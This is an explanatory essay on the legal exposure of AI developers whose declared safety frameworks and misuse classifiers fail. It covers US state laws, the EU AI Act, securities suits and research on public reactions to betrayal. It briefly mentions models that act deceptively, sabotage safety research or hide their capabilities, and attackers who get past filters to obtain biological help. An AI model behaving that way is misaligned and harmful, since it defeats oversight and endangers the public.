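In the second incident, the police arrive too late and sixty people die. This would count as harm from a catastrophic risk, provided that the model's help was expert-level and contributed materially to the deaths. The statute excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer whose model repeated textbook facts could therefore argue that the law did not cover the attack, much as OpenAI argues in the Florida State lawsuits that ChatGPT supplied only public information. A developer could not rely on the exclusion just by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same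 answer.

The developer would have 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer had stored no conversations, it might discover the incident long after it happened. The report would not be open to the public. The office will publish only anonymised totals each year, beginning in January 2027.

If the filter had been running as described and the company had reported on time, SB 53 would impose no penalty for the sixty deaths. A company that reported late or departed from its framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a single violation, that is less than $17,000 per death.

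Because of the numerical threshold, an attack by an ordinary user that killed 45 people and injured nobody else would probably not be reportable, even though a single injury would be enough if the attacker had used stolen weights.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned cybersecurity and came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said was the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution, as ChatGPT agent's biology rating had been. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026).

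OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, in case a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to OpenAI, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

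OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

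OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. Its handling of the evidence is harder to defend, because it assumed the cyber danger was present when it was uncertain, but assumed autonomy was absent despite being uncertain about that too. Under SB 53, OpenAI's compliance would depend largely on what its framework required on the day of release. An explanation in a system card can help show what OpenAI meant, but if that explanation changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the changed framework with a justification.

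California's attorney general has not publicly brought a case over the release. In February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. So the dispute hasn't shown how a court would read an ambiguous framework. Similar ambiguity could arise in biology, where a framework may make a safeguard depend on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help.

The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, which anyone could compare. Outsiders can't detect a switched-off filter this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The criticism is fair, though the law's whistleblower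 protections may matter most here, since an engineer would know that a filter was off.

A second dispute began in July, over a model that OpenAI had deployed internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's Critical standard for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development can continue. The head of the Midas Project agreed. Both relied on reports of the model's behaviour and had not seen OpenAI's own evaluation. California's law covers internal use as well as public releases, so a company could depart from its framework before any customer had access to a model. A biological incident might also involve an unreleased model, if an employee misused it or someone stole its weights.

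### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law, so the foiled plot would probably not have to be reported in New York either. The Act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and bans false statements, with the same good-faith exception. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, which gives the state slightly more basis for rejecting a vague document.

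The main difference is how quickly a developer must report. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. After the attack that killed sixty, a company could not wait to finish its internal investigation before telling the state.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can make rules and may consider requiring further reports, including information after an incident. California's law leaves such requirements to the legislature. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million. The final act rules out private claims under it and preserves a developer's right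 to argue that another person, such as the attacker, was responsible for the harm.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have used that rule against a company that had fully followed a bad framework. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped both this rule and the higher fines, and the rule was the more important of the two. The final version also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

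Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law otherwise mostly follows those of California and New York. It uses the same definitions and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later.

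From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require on-site review and restrict copying. The auditor's report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

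An auditor could find that a developer had broken its declaration before anyone was hurt. If a framework promised a classifier on all traffic, an auditor who examined the right records could discover a lapse like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats without the company's help. But an auditor who visits once a year could miss a short lapse, and the statute doesn't require anyone to test whether the classifier resists jailbreaks unless the framework promises such testing. California's SB 813 also provides for independent auditors, but its system is voluntary.

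### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates how a developer manages risk as well as whether it keeps its word. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. They must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

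The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed while Meta refused. Signatories to its safety chapter must write a safety framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and send it a report on each model before release. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

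The code is not law, so a signatory that departs from it has not automatically broken the AI Act. It would have to show that it met the Act's duties another way, as non-signatories must. The Act also has no general ban on false public statements about safety. If a developer's published claim about a filter was untrue, the Commission would mainly ask whether the missing filter left a systemic risk unmitigated. It could also fine the developer for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

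Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the rules. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the fine. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, which might worry a developer more than a fine.

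The EU has a much lower threshold for reporting than the US states. Serious incidents include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a single death or to serious harm to one person's health. Under the code, a signatory has to make an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death. It would have to report the attack that killed sixty, and one that killed two. The foiled plot would probably still not count, because it led to no harm. But the Commission could investigate whether the developer had done enough to prevent it, and could fine the company if it had not.

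The AI Act does not provide compensation for injured people. A breach of the Act could still help them claim it under the new Product Liability Directive, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety rules intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. It is unsettled whether the duties on general-purpose models are rules of that kind, and whether the directive covers deliberate attacks.

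### What a weak framework risks

The table compares how the laws treat the two invented incidents and what they require between incidents. The Illinois entries assume its 2028 duties are in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer departs from its framework and nobody is hurt | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fine if the departure also breaks the AI Act |
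| Sixty people die although the developer kept to its framework | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Fine if the developer did too little to mitigate the risk |
| Time to report the sixty deaths | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days under the code |
| Duty to report the foiled plot | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Annual audit | Commission can inspect and evaluate |

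In the three US states, a developer faces the least legal risk if its framework promises little. A single software fault could put a company in breach of the law if it had promised to screen every conversation, while a promise to "consider appropriate monitoring" would be hard to break. An Illinois auditor could certify that a company had followed an almost empty framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes the fact that developers write the standards by which others judge them.

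Under state law, a framework that left out one of the ten required topics would not comply, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Developers must also describe how they incorporate industry best practices, so a company that ignored the common practice of screening biology conversations would have to explain the omission or write something misleading. If it claimed elsewhere to have strong protection, the ban on false statements would apply to that claim.

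A developer might try to keep its strict promises out of the framework the law requires it to follow. After an incident, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that SB 53 requires the company to follow only its separate framework for the California and EU rules, not its Preparedness Framework. The attorney general could answer that the Preparedness Framework fits the statute's broad definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Even if the company won that argument, it could not lawfully make materially false claims about following either document.

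A company with a weak framework faces larger risks under other laws. In a negligence suit over the sixty deaths, it could lose even if it had kept every promise, because a jury could compare it with stricter competitors and decide it had taken too little care. In Europe, the Commission could conclude that the framework itself failed to mitigate a systemic risk, even before an attack.

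## Could shareholders sue over a developer's safety statements?

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers the important facts about its business. If it says something false and the share price drops when the truth comes out, those buyers can sue over their losses. They are better placed to sue than people hurt in a biological attack, who could rarely show that they had believed anything the developer said.

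Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. These new owners can't vote the managers out. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. A lawsuit is therefore one of the few ways the new shareholders could hold the company to its safety statements.

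OpenAI had no shares on a stock exchange when Anthropic listed. A company can submit drafts of its filing confidentially, so outsiders may learn late that it plans to list. Anthropic did so on 1 June, almost five months before its public filing, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, made under a 1934 statute. It applies to private sales as well as listed shares. An investor who sues under it must prove that:

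- the company made a materially false statement, or left out a fact that it needed to include to keep its statement from misleading
- it did so knowingly or recklessly
- the statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security
- the investor relied on the statement
- the investor lost money
- the falsehood caused the loss

Shareholders could prove reliance much more easily than the railway passengers could in a fraud claim. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public, so courts may presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on those statements. An investor could therefore have a claim over a false statement about a biology classifier, even if they had never heard of the classifier.

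Materiality is also easier to show, because investors care about anything that could cost the company a lot of money. Anthropic has told investors that a safety failure could damage its business, which supplies much of the argument. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to the brand and advises investors to look for disclosure of serious safety incidents.

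Proving what the company knew is harder. Since 1995, investors have had to open their case with facts that strongly suggest knowledge or recklessness, usually before they can demand internal documents. If a filter had been off, they would probably need a whistleblower or a company disclosure to show that managers knew.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it easier for some investors to sue. It covers the registration statement, which for an IPO is Form S-1. Investors must show that, when the statement took effect, it misstated a material fact or omitted one that the law required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading. They usually don't have to prove that they relied on the error, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company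 can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the share price fall.

Suppose a company had written in its S-1 that a classifier screened every public conversation, when an unnoticed software fault had switched it off. A Rule 10b-5 claim would fail because no one knew about the fault, but a Section 11 claim could succeed if the lapse was important to investors.

But Section 11 limits damages to the price the investor paid, capped at the offer price, minus the value of the shares when the investor sues or the price at which they were sold. Anthropic's offer price was $83, and the first trade was at $111.50. Someone who bought in that trade and still held the shares at $70 when she sued would have lost $41.50 a share but could claim at most $13. If the price had fallen only to $90, she could claim nothing.

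In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court also held that investors must show that their own shares came from the registration statement they are challenging. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove that her shares came from the IPO. No one can sue under Section 11 more than three years after the offering, so an attack in 2030 would come too late for such a suit.

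Neither claim requires a physical injury, so shareholders could sue even over a foiled plot if news of it exposed a false statement and the share price fell.

Shareholders would still have to separate the effect of the false statement from that of the attack, because the shares would probably fall even if everything the company had said was true. Some of the fall might have nothing to do with the company's conduct. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business. If the attacker had used a competitor's model, Anthropic's investors could lose billions and have no claim.

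### Does the protection for predictions cover an IPO?

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Private investors can't win a suit over such a statement if the company gave meaningful warnings alongside it, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an IPO, so it doesn't protect the predictions in Anthropic's S-1. Courts also apply a similar doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which can still defeat a claim over a prediction if specific warnings accompanied it. Neither rule protects a false statement about what a company is doing now.

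Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a pledge on the first day of trading that would test this boundary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic's lawyers would call this a plan and claim the safe harbour. Investors could answer that he made the statement in connection with the IPO, so it falls outside the safe harbour. Either way, investors would need evidence that Anthropic had already decided, when he spoke, to release a model before its tests were complete, because an attack alone would not make the pledge false.

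Companies often describe their safeguards in statements of belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could be actionable if the company wrote it after its own testers had reported that the safeguards were inadequate.

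### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results and figures for its long-term commitments, and again on 10 November to set a price range of $70 to $78. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

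The passages on biology are short. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one in which Anthropic, after describing cyberattacks that have already happened, writes that other misuse, "including in the domain of biology", could cause even greater harm. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports a warning that people could use Anthropic's models to help develop chemical and biological weapons, and that the protections could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended".

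Other warnings describe how that might happen, and together they cover all six routes to an incident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warnings that users may get around its classifiers and monitoring, that these safeguards may become outdated, and that someone may disable them by accident. Anthropic also warns that its customer checks differ between the channels people use to reach Claude, and that it may fail to identify an ability it should restrict. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that hackers may gain access to its models. The warning about incidents at other companies covers users who turn to another company's model.

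CBS News also reports that Anthropic may not be able to insure itself adequately against lawsuits over harm from its models. Anthropic writes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe. Shareholders would then bear much of the loss through a fall in the value of their shares. If the company went bankrupt, US law would put victims ahead of shareholders, whose claims for losses on their shares rank no higher than the shares themselves.

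Alongside these warnings, Anthropic told investors that it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. "Designed to block" is careful wording, since a safeguard can fail at what it was designed to do. But investors could object that a company does not "have" a guardrail that it has switched off. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company said it believed the market would reward work on safety but conceded that the returns were unclear.

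Two critics thought the filing still disclosed too little. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else, and he wants a second prospectus for the public. A commentary on the blog thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Securities law was never meant to provide the public disclosure Chakravorti wants. The commentary's criticism would matter in court only if investors could show that a particular passage was misleading.

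### A mine, an oil rig and a software company

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and that its rate of lost-time injuries was better than the industry average. When the share price fell, investors sued under Rule 10b-5, alleging that the injury figures were unreliable and that the company routinely broke safety rules to keep producing coal. In March 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed in December 2013 to settle for $265 million.

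Massey had offered an injury rate as evidence for its statement that "safety comes first," which gave investors a claim they could test. The slogan alone would look like puffery, meaning promotional language too vague to sue over. A developer that publishes the share of dangerous prompts its classifier blocks is also offering a testable figure as evidence of safety.

The criminal case over Massey went differently. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, with securities offences, partly over a statement after the explosion that the company strove to comply with all regulations at all times. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards but acquitted him of the securities charges. Juries don't give reasons, but prosecutors had to prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt, and it is hard to prove that a company did not strive to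 comply.

The timing of a company's statement can decide whether investors can sue over it as a group, as BP's investors learned. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting a huge oil spill. BP had been telling investors about its progress on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks) since a 2005 refinery explosion in Texas killed 15 workers. Investors alleged that BP had misled them about the reach of its new safety system, which did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. After the explosion, BP also said that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, when its own estimates were much higher.

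In 2014 a federal judge in Texas let investors who bought BP shares after the Deepwater Horizon explosion sue as a class, but not those who bought before it. The Fifth Circuit upheld both rulings in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015). The earlier buyers said BP had hidden the true risk of a disaster and sought compensation for what they lost when it happened. But some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the risk was higher, so the court would have had to examine each buyer's decision. The later buyers said they had all paid a price inflated by BP's low estimate of the spill, and experts could measure that inflation for the whole class. The later buyers settled for $175 million in 2016. BP had already settled with the SEC over its spill estimates in 2012, for $525 million.

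If other courts followed this reasoning, investors who bought a developer's shares before an attack would have trouble suing together over an understated risk of misuse. The developer could face more legal risk from what it said in the days after the attack. If it announced that its classifier had been running throughout, and its logs showed otherwise, investors who bought after the announcement would have much the same claim as BP's later buyers.

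The closest case to one about an AI developer's published safeguards is the SEC's action against SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. Hackers hid malicious code in an update that SolarWinds sent to its customers, and the attack became public in December 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had posted on its website for customers in 2017, the year before it listed its shares, and left up. In it, SolarWinds claimed to enforce strong passwords and limit employees' access to sensitive systems.

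In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found that press releases, blog posts and podcasts about the company's commitment to security were puffery, and that its SEC filings adequately described the risk of a cyberattack. He also rejected the SEC's objections to what SolarWinds told investors immediately after the attack. But he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that company staff knew the statement's claims about passwords and access were untrue. The company had written the statement for customers, but this did not protect it because investors could read it too.

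The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds on 20 November 2025, in an agreement that stops it from suing again over the same claims. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. Shareholders had settled their own suit against the company for $26 million in 2022.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* state that its thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons, "map to required security and deployment mitigations". That is less specific than SolarWinds's claim about passwords. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 safeguards report details which classifiers run and when, so it is closer to the statements over which Judge Engelmayer let the SolarWinds case proceed. Anthropic published the report before its listing, but SolarWinds had also published its Security Statement before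 listing.

### When investors sued over exaggerated AI

Investors have brought many suits accusing companies of overstating what their AI can do. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed one against Tesla and Elon Musk over claims about the safety and abilities of Tesla's driver-assistance software. She held that some statements were protected predictions, and that investors had not adequately shown that the rest were false or that Musk knew they were false. In August 2025 another California judge dismissed a suit against GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, and treated much of the company's praise for its AI features as puffery.

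Companies lose this protection when they claim that something exists. In January 2025 a New York judge let IPO investors proceed with a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture. The company had said it used AI in its logistics, and the investors alleged that there was little sign that it did.

A developer's general assurances would therefore probably survive a shareholder suit, as would most of its forecasts, especially if it had given specific warnings. A statement that a particular filter covers particular traffic would be as open to a suit as GigaCloud's. The risk from OpenAI's claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" falls between these, because the claim is a forecast but isn't qualified by words like "we believe".

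### Does warning investors weaken the public assurance?

A warning can make an assurance more accurate. Anthropic told the public in 2025 that some attackers would probably get past its safeguards, and it told investors much the same in 2026, so the two statements would still be consistent if an attacker defeated a working filter. OpenAI would have more to explain if it listed its shares, because a standard warning that safeguards may fail would be hard to reconcile with its use of "cannot". Lawyers for the victims or the investors could cite both statements.

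Warning investors about a risk does not excuse a false statement about current facts. SolarWinds had adequately warned investors about cyberattacks, but the claims over statements on its website went ahead. A prospectus would also do little to correct a false impression among users, because few of them read one.

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, allowed investors to sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

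Anthropic's S-1 warns that someone might disable its classifiers by accident. Constantin reports that the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed that lapse in August, two months before it published the S-1, so investors would find it hard to argue that the market didn't know. They would have a much stronger claim if Anthropic repeated the warning in a later annual report while knowing of another lapse it had not disclosed.

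The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 may help victims more than shareholders. An investor who buys shares after reading that biological safeguards may fail has accepted some of that risk, but a victim, such as a passenger in a railway station, has not. In a negligence suit, the victim's lawyers could cite the S-1 alongside Anthropic's earlier warnings to show that the company knew its checks on customers were uneven and that its insurance might not cover the harm.

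## Is the public harsher on a broken safety promise than on no promise?

Public opinion would affect an AI developer after a biological incident. Customers could leave, voters could press for new laws, and jurors would bring their own sense of fairness to a negligence trial. One prediction is that declared safeguards would soften the blame, because people would see a record of care and give the company credit for trying. The other is that a broken promise would make people feel betrayed as well as harmed, so they would judge the company more harshly than one that had promised nothing.

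The evidence is mixed. It suggests that people would be harsher on a company that announced a filter and didn't run it than on one that promised nothing, but it is much less clear about a company whose working filter an attacker defeated. The experiments deal with airbags, music downloads and companies' social records, not AI or biological weapons, so applying them to a biological incident requires inference.

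### When a safety device does the harm

The best-known evidence of betrayal aversion comes from a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of one car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the car with the 2% risk. When the airbag was left out and the choice was between 2% and 1.01%, people chose the lower number, so they had understood the figures.

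Most people chose a car in which about 200 drivers would die in 10,000 serious accidents over one in which about 101 would die, accepting 99 extra deaths to avoid one caused by the airbag. Koehler and Gershoff ran similar studies with vaccines and smoke alarms. Caldeira, Albino and colleagues (2015), in *Influência da aversão à traição sobre o comportamento do consumidor*, found the same aversion in three airbag experiments with 525 Brazilian university students, who may not be typical car buyers.

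The effect depends on how the protection fails. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five more studies, which found that people were less averse to betrayal when the harm came from an omission instead of an action, and when they were choosing for somebody else. A classifier that misses a dangerous request is more like an airbag that fails to open than one that kills the driver, so the 2003 result applies only weakly to it. But people may not separate the filter from the model behind it. If they think the company's product taught the attacker, they will see the harm as the result of an action.

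Koehler and Gershoff also found that the sense of betrayal grows with the betrayer's duty to protect. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) gives the example of treason, which participants considered a greater betrayal when committed by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. A developer that publishes a security standard and calls its safeguards robust takes on a duty to protect closer to the officer's.

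People differ a good deal in how much betrayal bothers them. Aimone and colleagues had 56 economics students play two versions of a game in which they could keep a safe sum or risk it. In one version another student decided whether to share the gains fairly, and in the other chance decided, with the same odds. To take the risk, 44.6% required better odds when a person decided than when chance did, but 32.1% did the opposite. On average, participants wanted a 53.5% chance of fair treatment from a person and 49.4% from a random draw. The sample was small, but the split is a reason to expect a divided public after an incident.

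### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating seems honest, and in their studies condemnation gave that impression more convincingly than a direct claim to behave well. People then feel deceived when they learn the truth. In one online study, participants thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of one who downloaded music and denied it.

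A company's statement that it has a filter is closer to the denial than to the condemnation. But developers also tell others how to behave. Anthropic, for example, has called for vetting users before giving them advanced biological help. If an attacker got such help from Claude without vetting, Anthropic would look like the character who condemned the downloads.

Admitting the fault in advance changed the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a further study of "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing. Anthropic's published warnings that some attackers will get past its safeguards might help it in the same way, if the public had heard them.

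Other research suggests the opposite. Huppert, summarising a 2023 paper, reports that people are penalised for hypocrisy but penalised more for admitting to moral nuance. In that paper's experiments on honesty, people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and then lied, were judged more harshly than people who said that lying is never acceptable and lied anyway.

The two results are compatible, because the honest hypocrites still condemned the behaviour, while the people with nuanced views partly excused it. A developer that says "nobody should get this help, and we may fail to stop everyone" resembles an honest hypocrite. A developer that says it has accepted some risk of mass casualties so that it blocks fewer requests is taking a nuanced position, and the public might punish it more than a rival that promised perfect safety and failed.

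In experiments published in 2009, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz told participants that a firm's conduct contradicted its statements about social responsibility. Participants saw more hypocrisy when the firm's statement came before they learned of the conduct than when it came afterwards. Declared safeguards nearly always come before an incident, so developers are in the position that made firms look more hypocritical.

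Wagner, Lutz and Weitz also found that people saw firms as less hypocritical when their statements were more abstract, or when they had warned in advance that they might fall short ("inoculation"). The first result gives companies an incentive to be vague. After an incident, OpenAI's sentence about taking biological misuse seriously would probably do it less harm with the public than its claim that two checks run on all agent traffic, although the specific claim is far more useful to anyone assessing the product.

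The hypocrisy penalty varies by country. Daniel Effron, Hazel Rose Markus and colleagues (2018) found that participants in the United States condemned a misdeed more when it contradicted what the person had preached, and that this difference was smaller among participants in Indonesia, India and Japan. A developer that sells a model worldwide might face different reactions to the same broken promise in different countries.

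### Does a good reputation protect a company?

Car recalls show how customers responded to real failures, whereas experiments test reactions to invented characters and firms. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied recalls in the US car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed firms suffered a larger market penalty than less reputed firms. They argue that a defect violates buyers' expectations more when those expectations were higher.

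The penalty was smaller if customers had few substitutes of equal reputation, or if the firm specialised and had a focused identity. Anthropic might benefit from the lack of substitutes, since a business that chose it for its safety record would have few developers with a similar reputation to turn to. However, car buyers were reacting to a defect that endangered them, while almost all of Claude's users would be in no more danger after an attack than before it. Some might care mainly about whether they could still get their work done.

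Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, add that a product's reputation can have a different effect from its maker's reputation. People may know ChatGPT well but know little about OpenAI's safety policies, so a reputation for careful policies may matter less to most users than to regulators and large customers.

Most researchers have looked for the benefits of a good reputation (Rhee 2009), and some have found them. Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen (2009) examined how share prices reacted to 178 legal and regulatory actions against US companies between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had done more for society at large lost less value. Efforts to benefit a company's own trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, brought no such protection. This supports the prediction that care softens blame, although the study measured investors' judgement,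 not the public's.

A study by Jay Janney and Steve Gove (2011) helps to reconcile these findings. They looked at the scandal over backdated stock options, in which US companies had secretly chosen favourable dates for executives' share awards. A good general record of social responsibility partly protected companies when the news came out, but a good reputation for corporate governance, the area in which they had failed, made the reaction worse. By analogy, a developer's charitable giving or medical research might earn it some sympathy after a biological attack, while a reputation for biological safeguards could count against it.

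Experiments have not settled this question. *Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (Chen, Hang and colleagues, 2020) examines how a firm's earlier record affects whether people see it as hypocritical after misconduct. The effect probably depends on what people believe the firm's motives were. If so, an internal message showing that an AI developer's managers left a filter off to save money would be much more damaging than one showing a software fault.

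### A filter that was off and a filter that was beaten

The case for a harsher reaction is strongest if the company had said a filter was running and it wasn't. People would have received false information about something the company had asked them to trust it on. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish between firms that seem hypocritical because of deceptive practices and those that seem so through inconsistency alone. The company could face both charges if staff knew the filter was off. Even if nobody knew, people could still see the inconsistency, so an honest mistake might reduce their anger without removing it.

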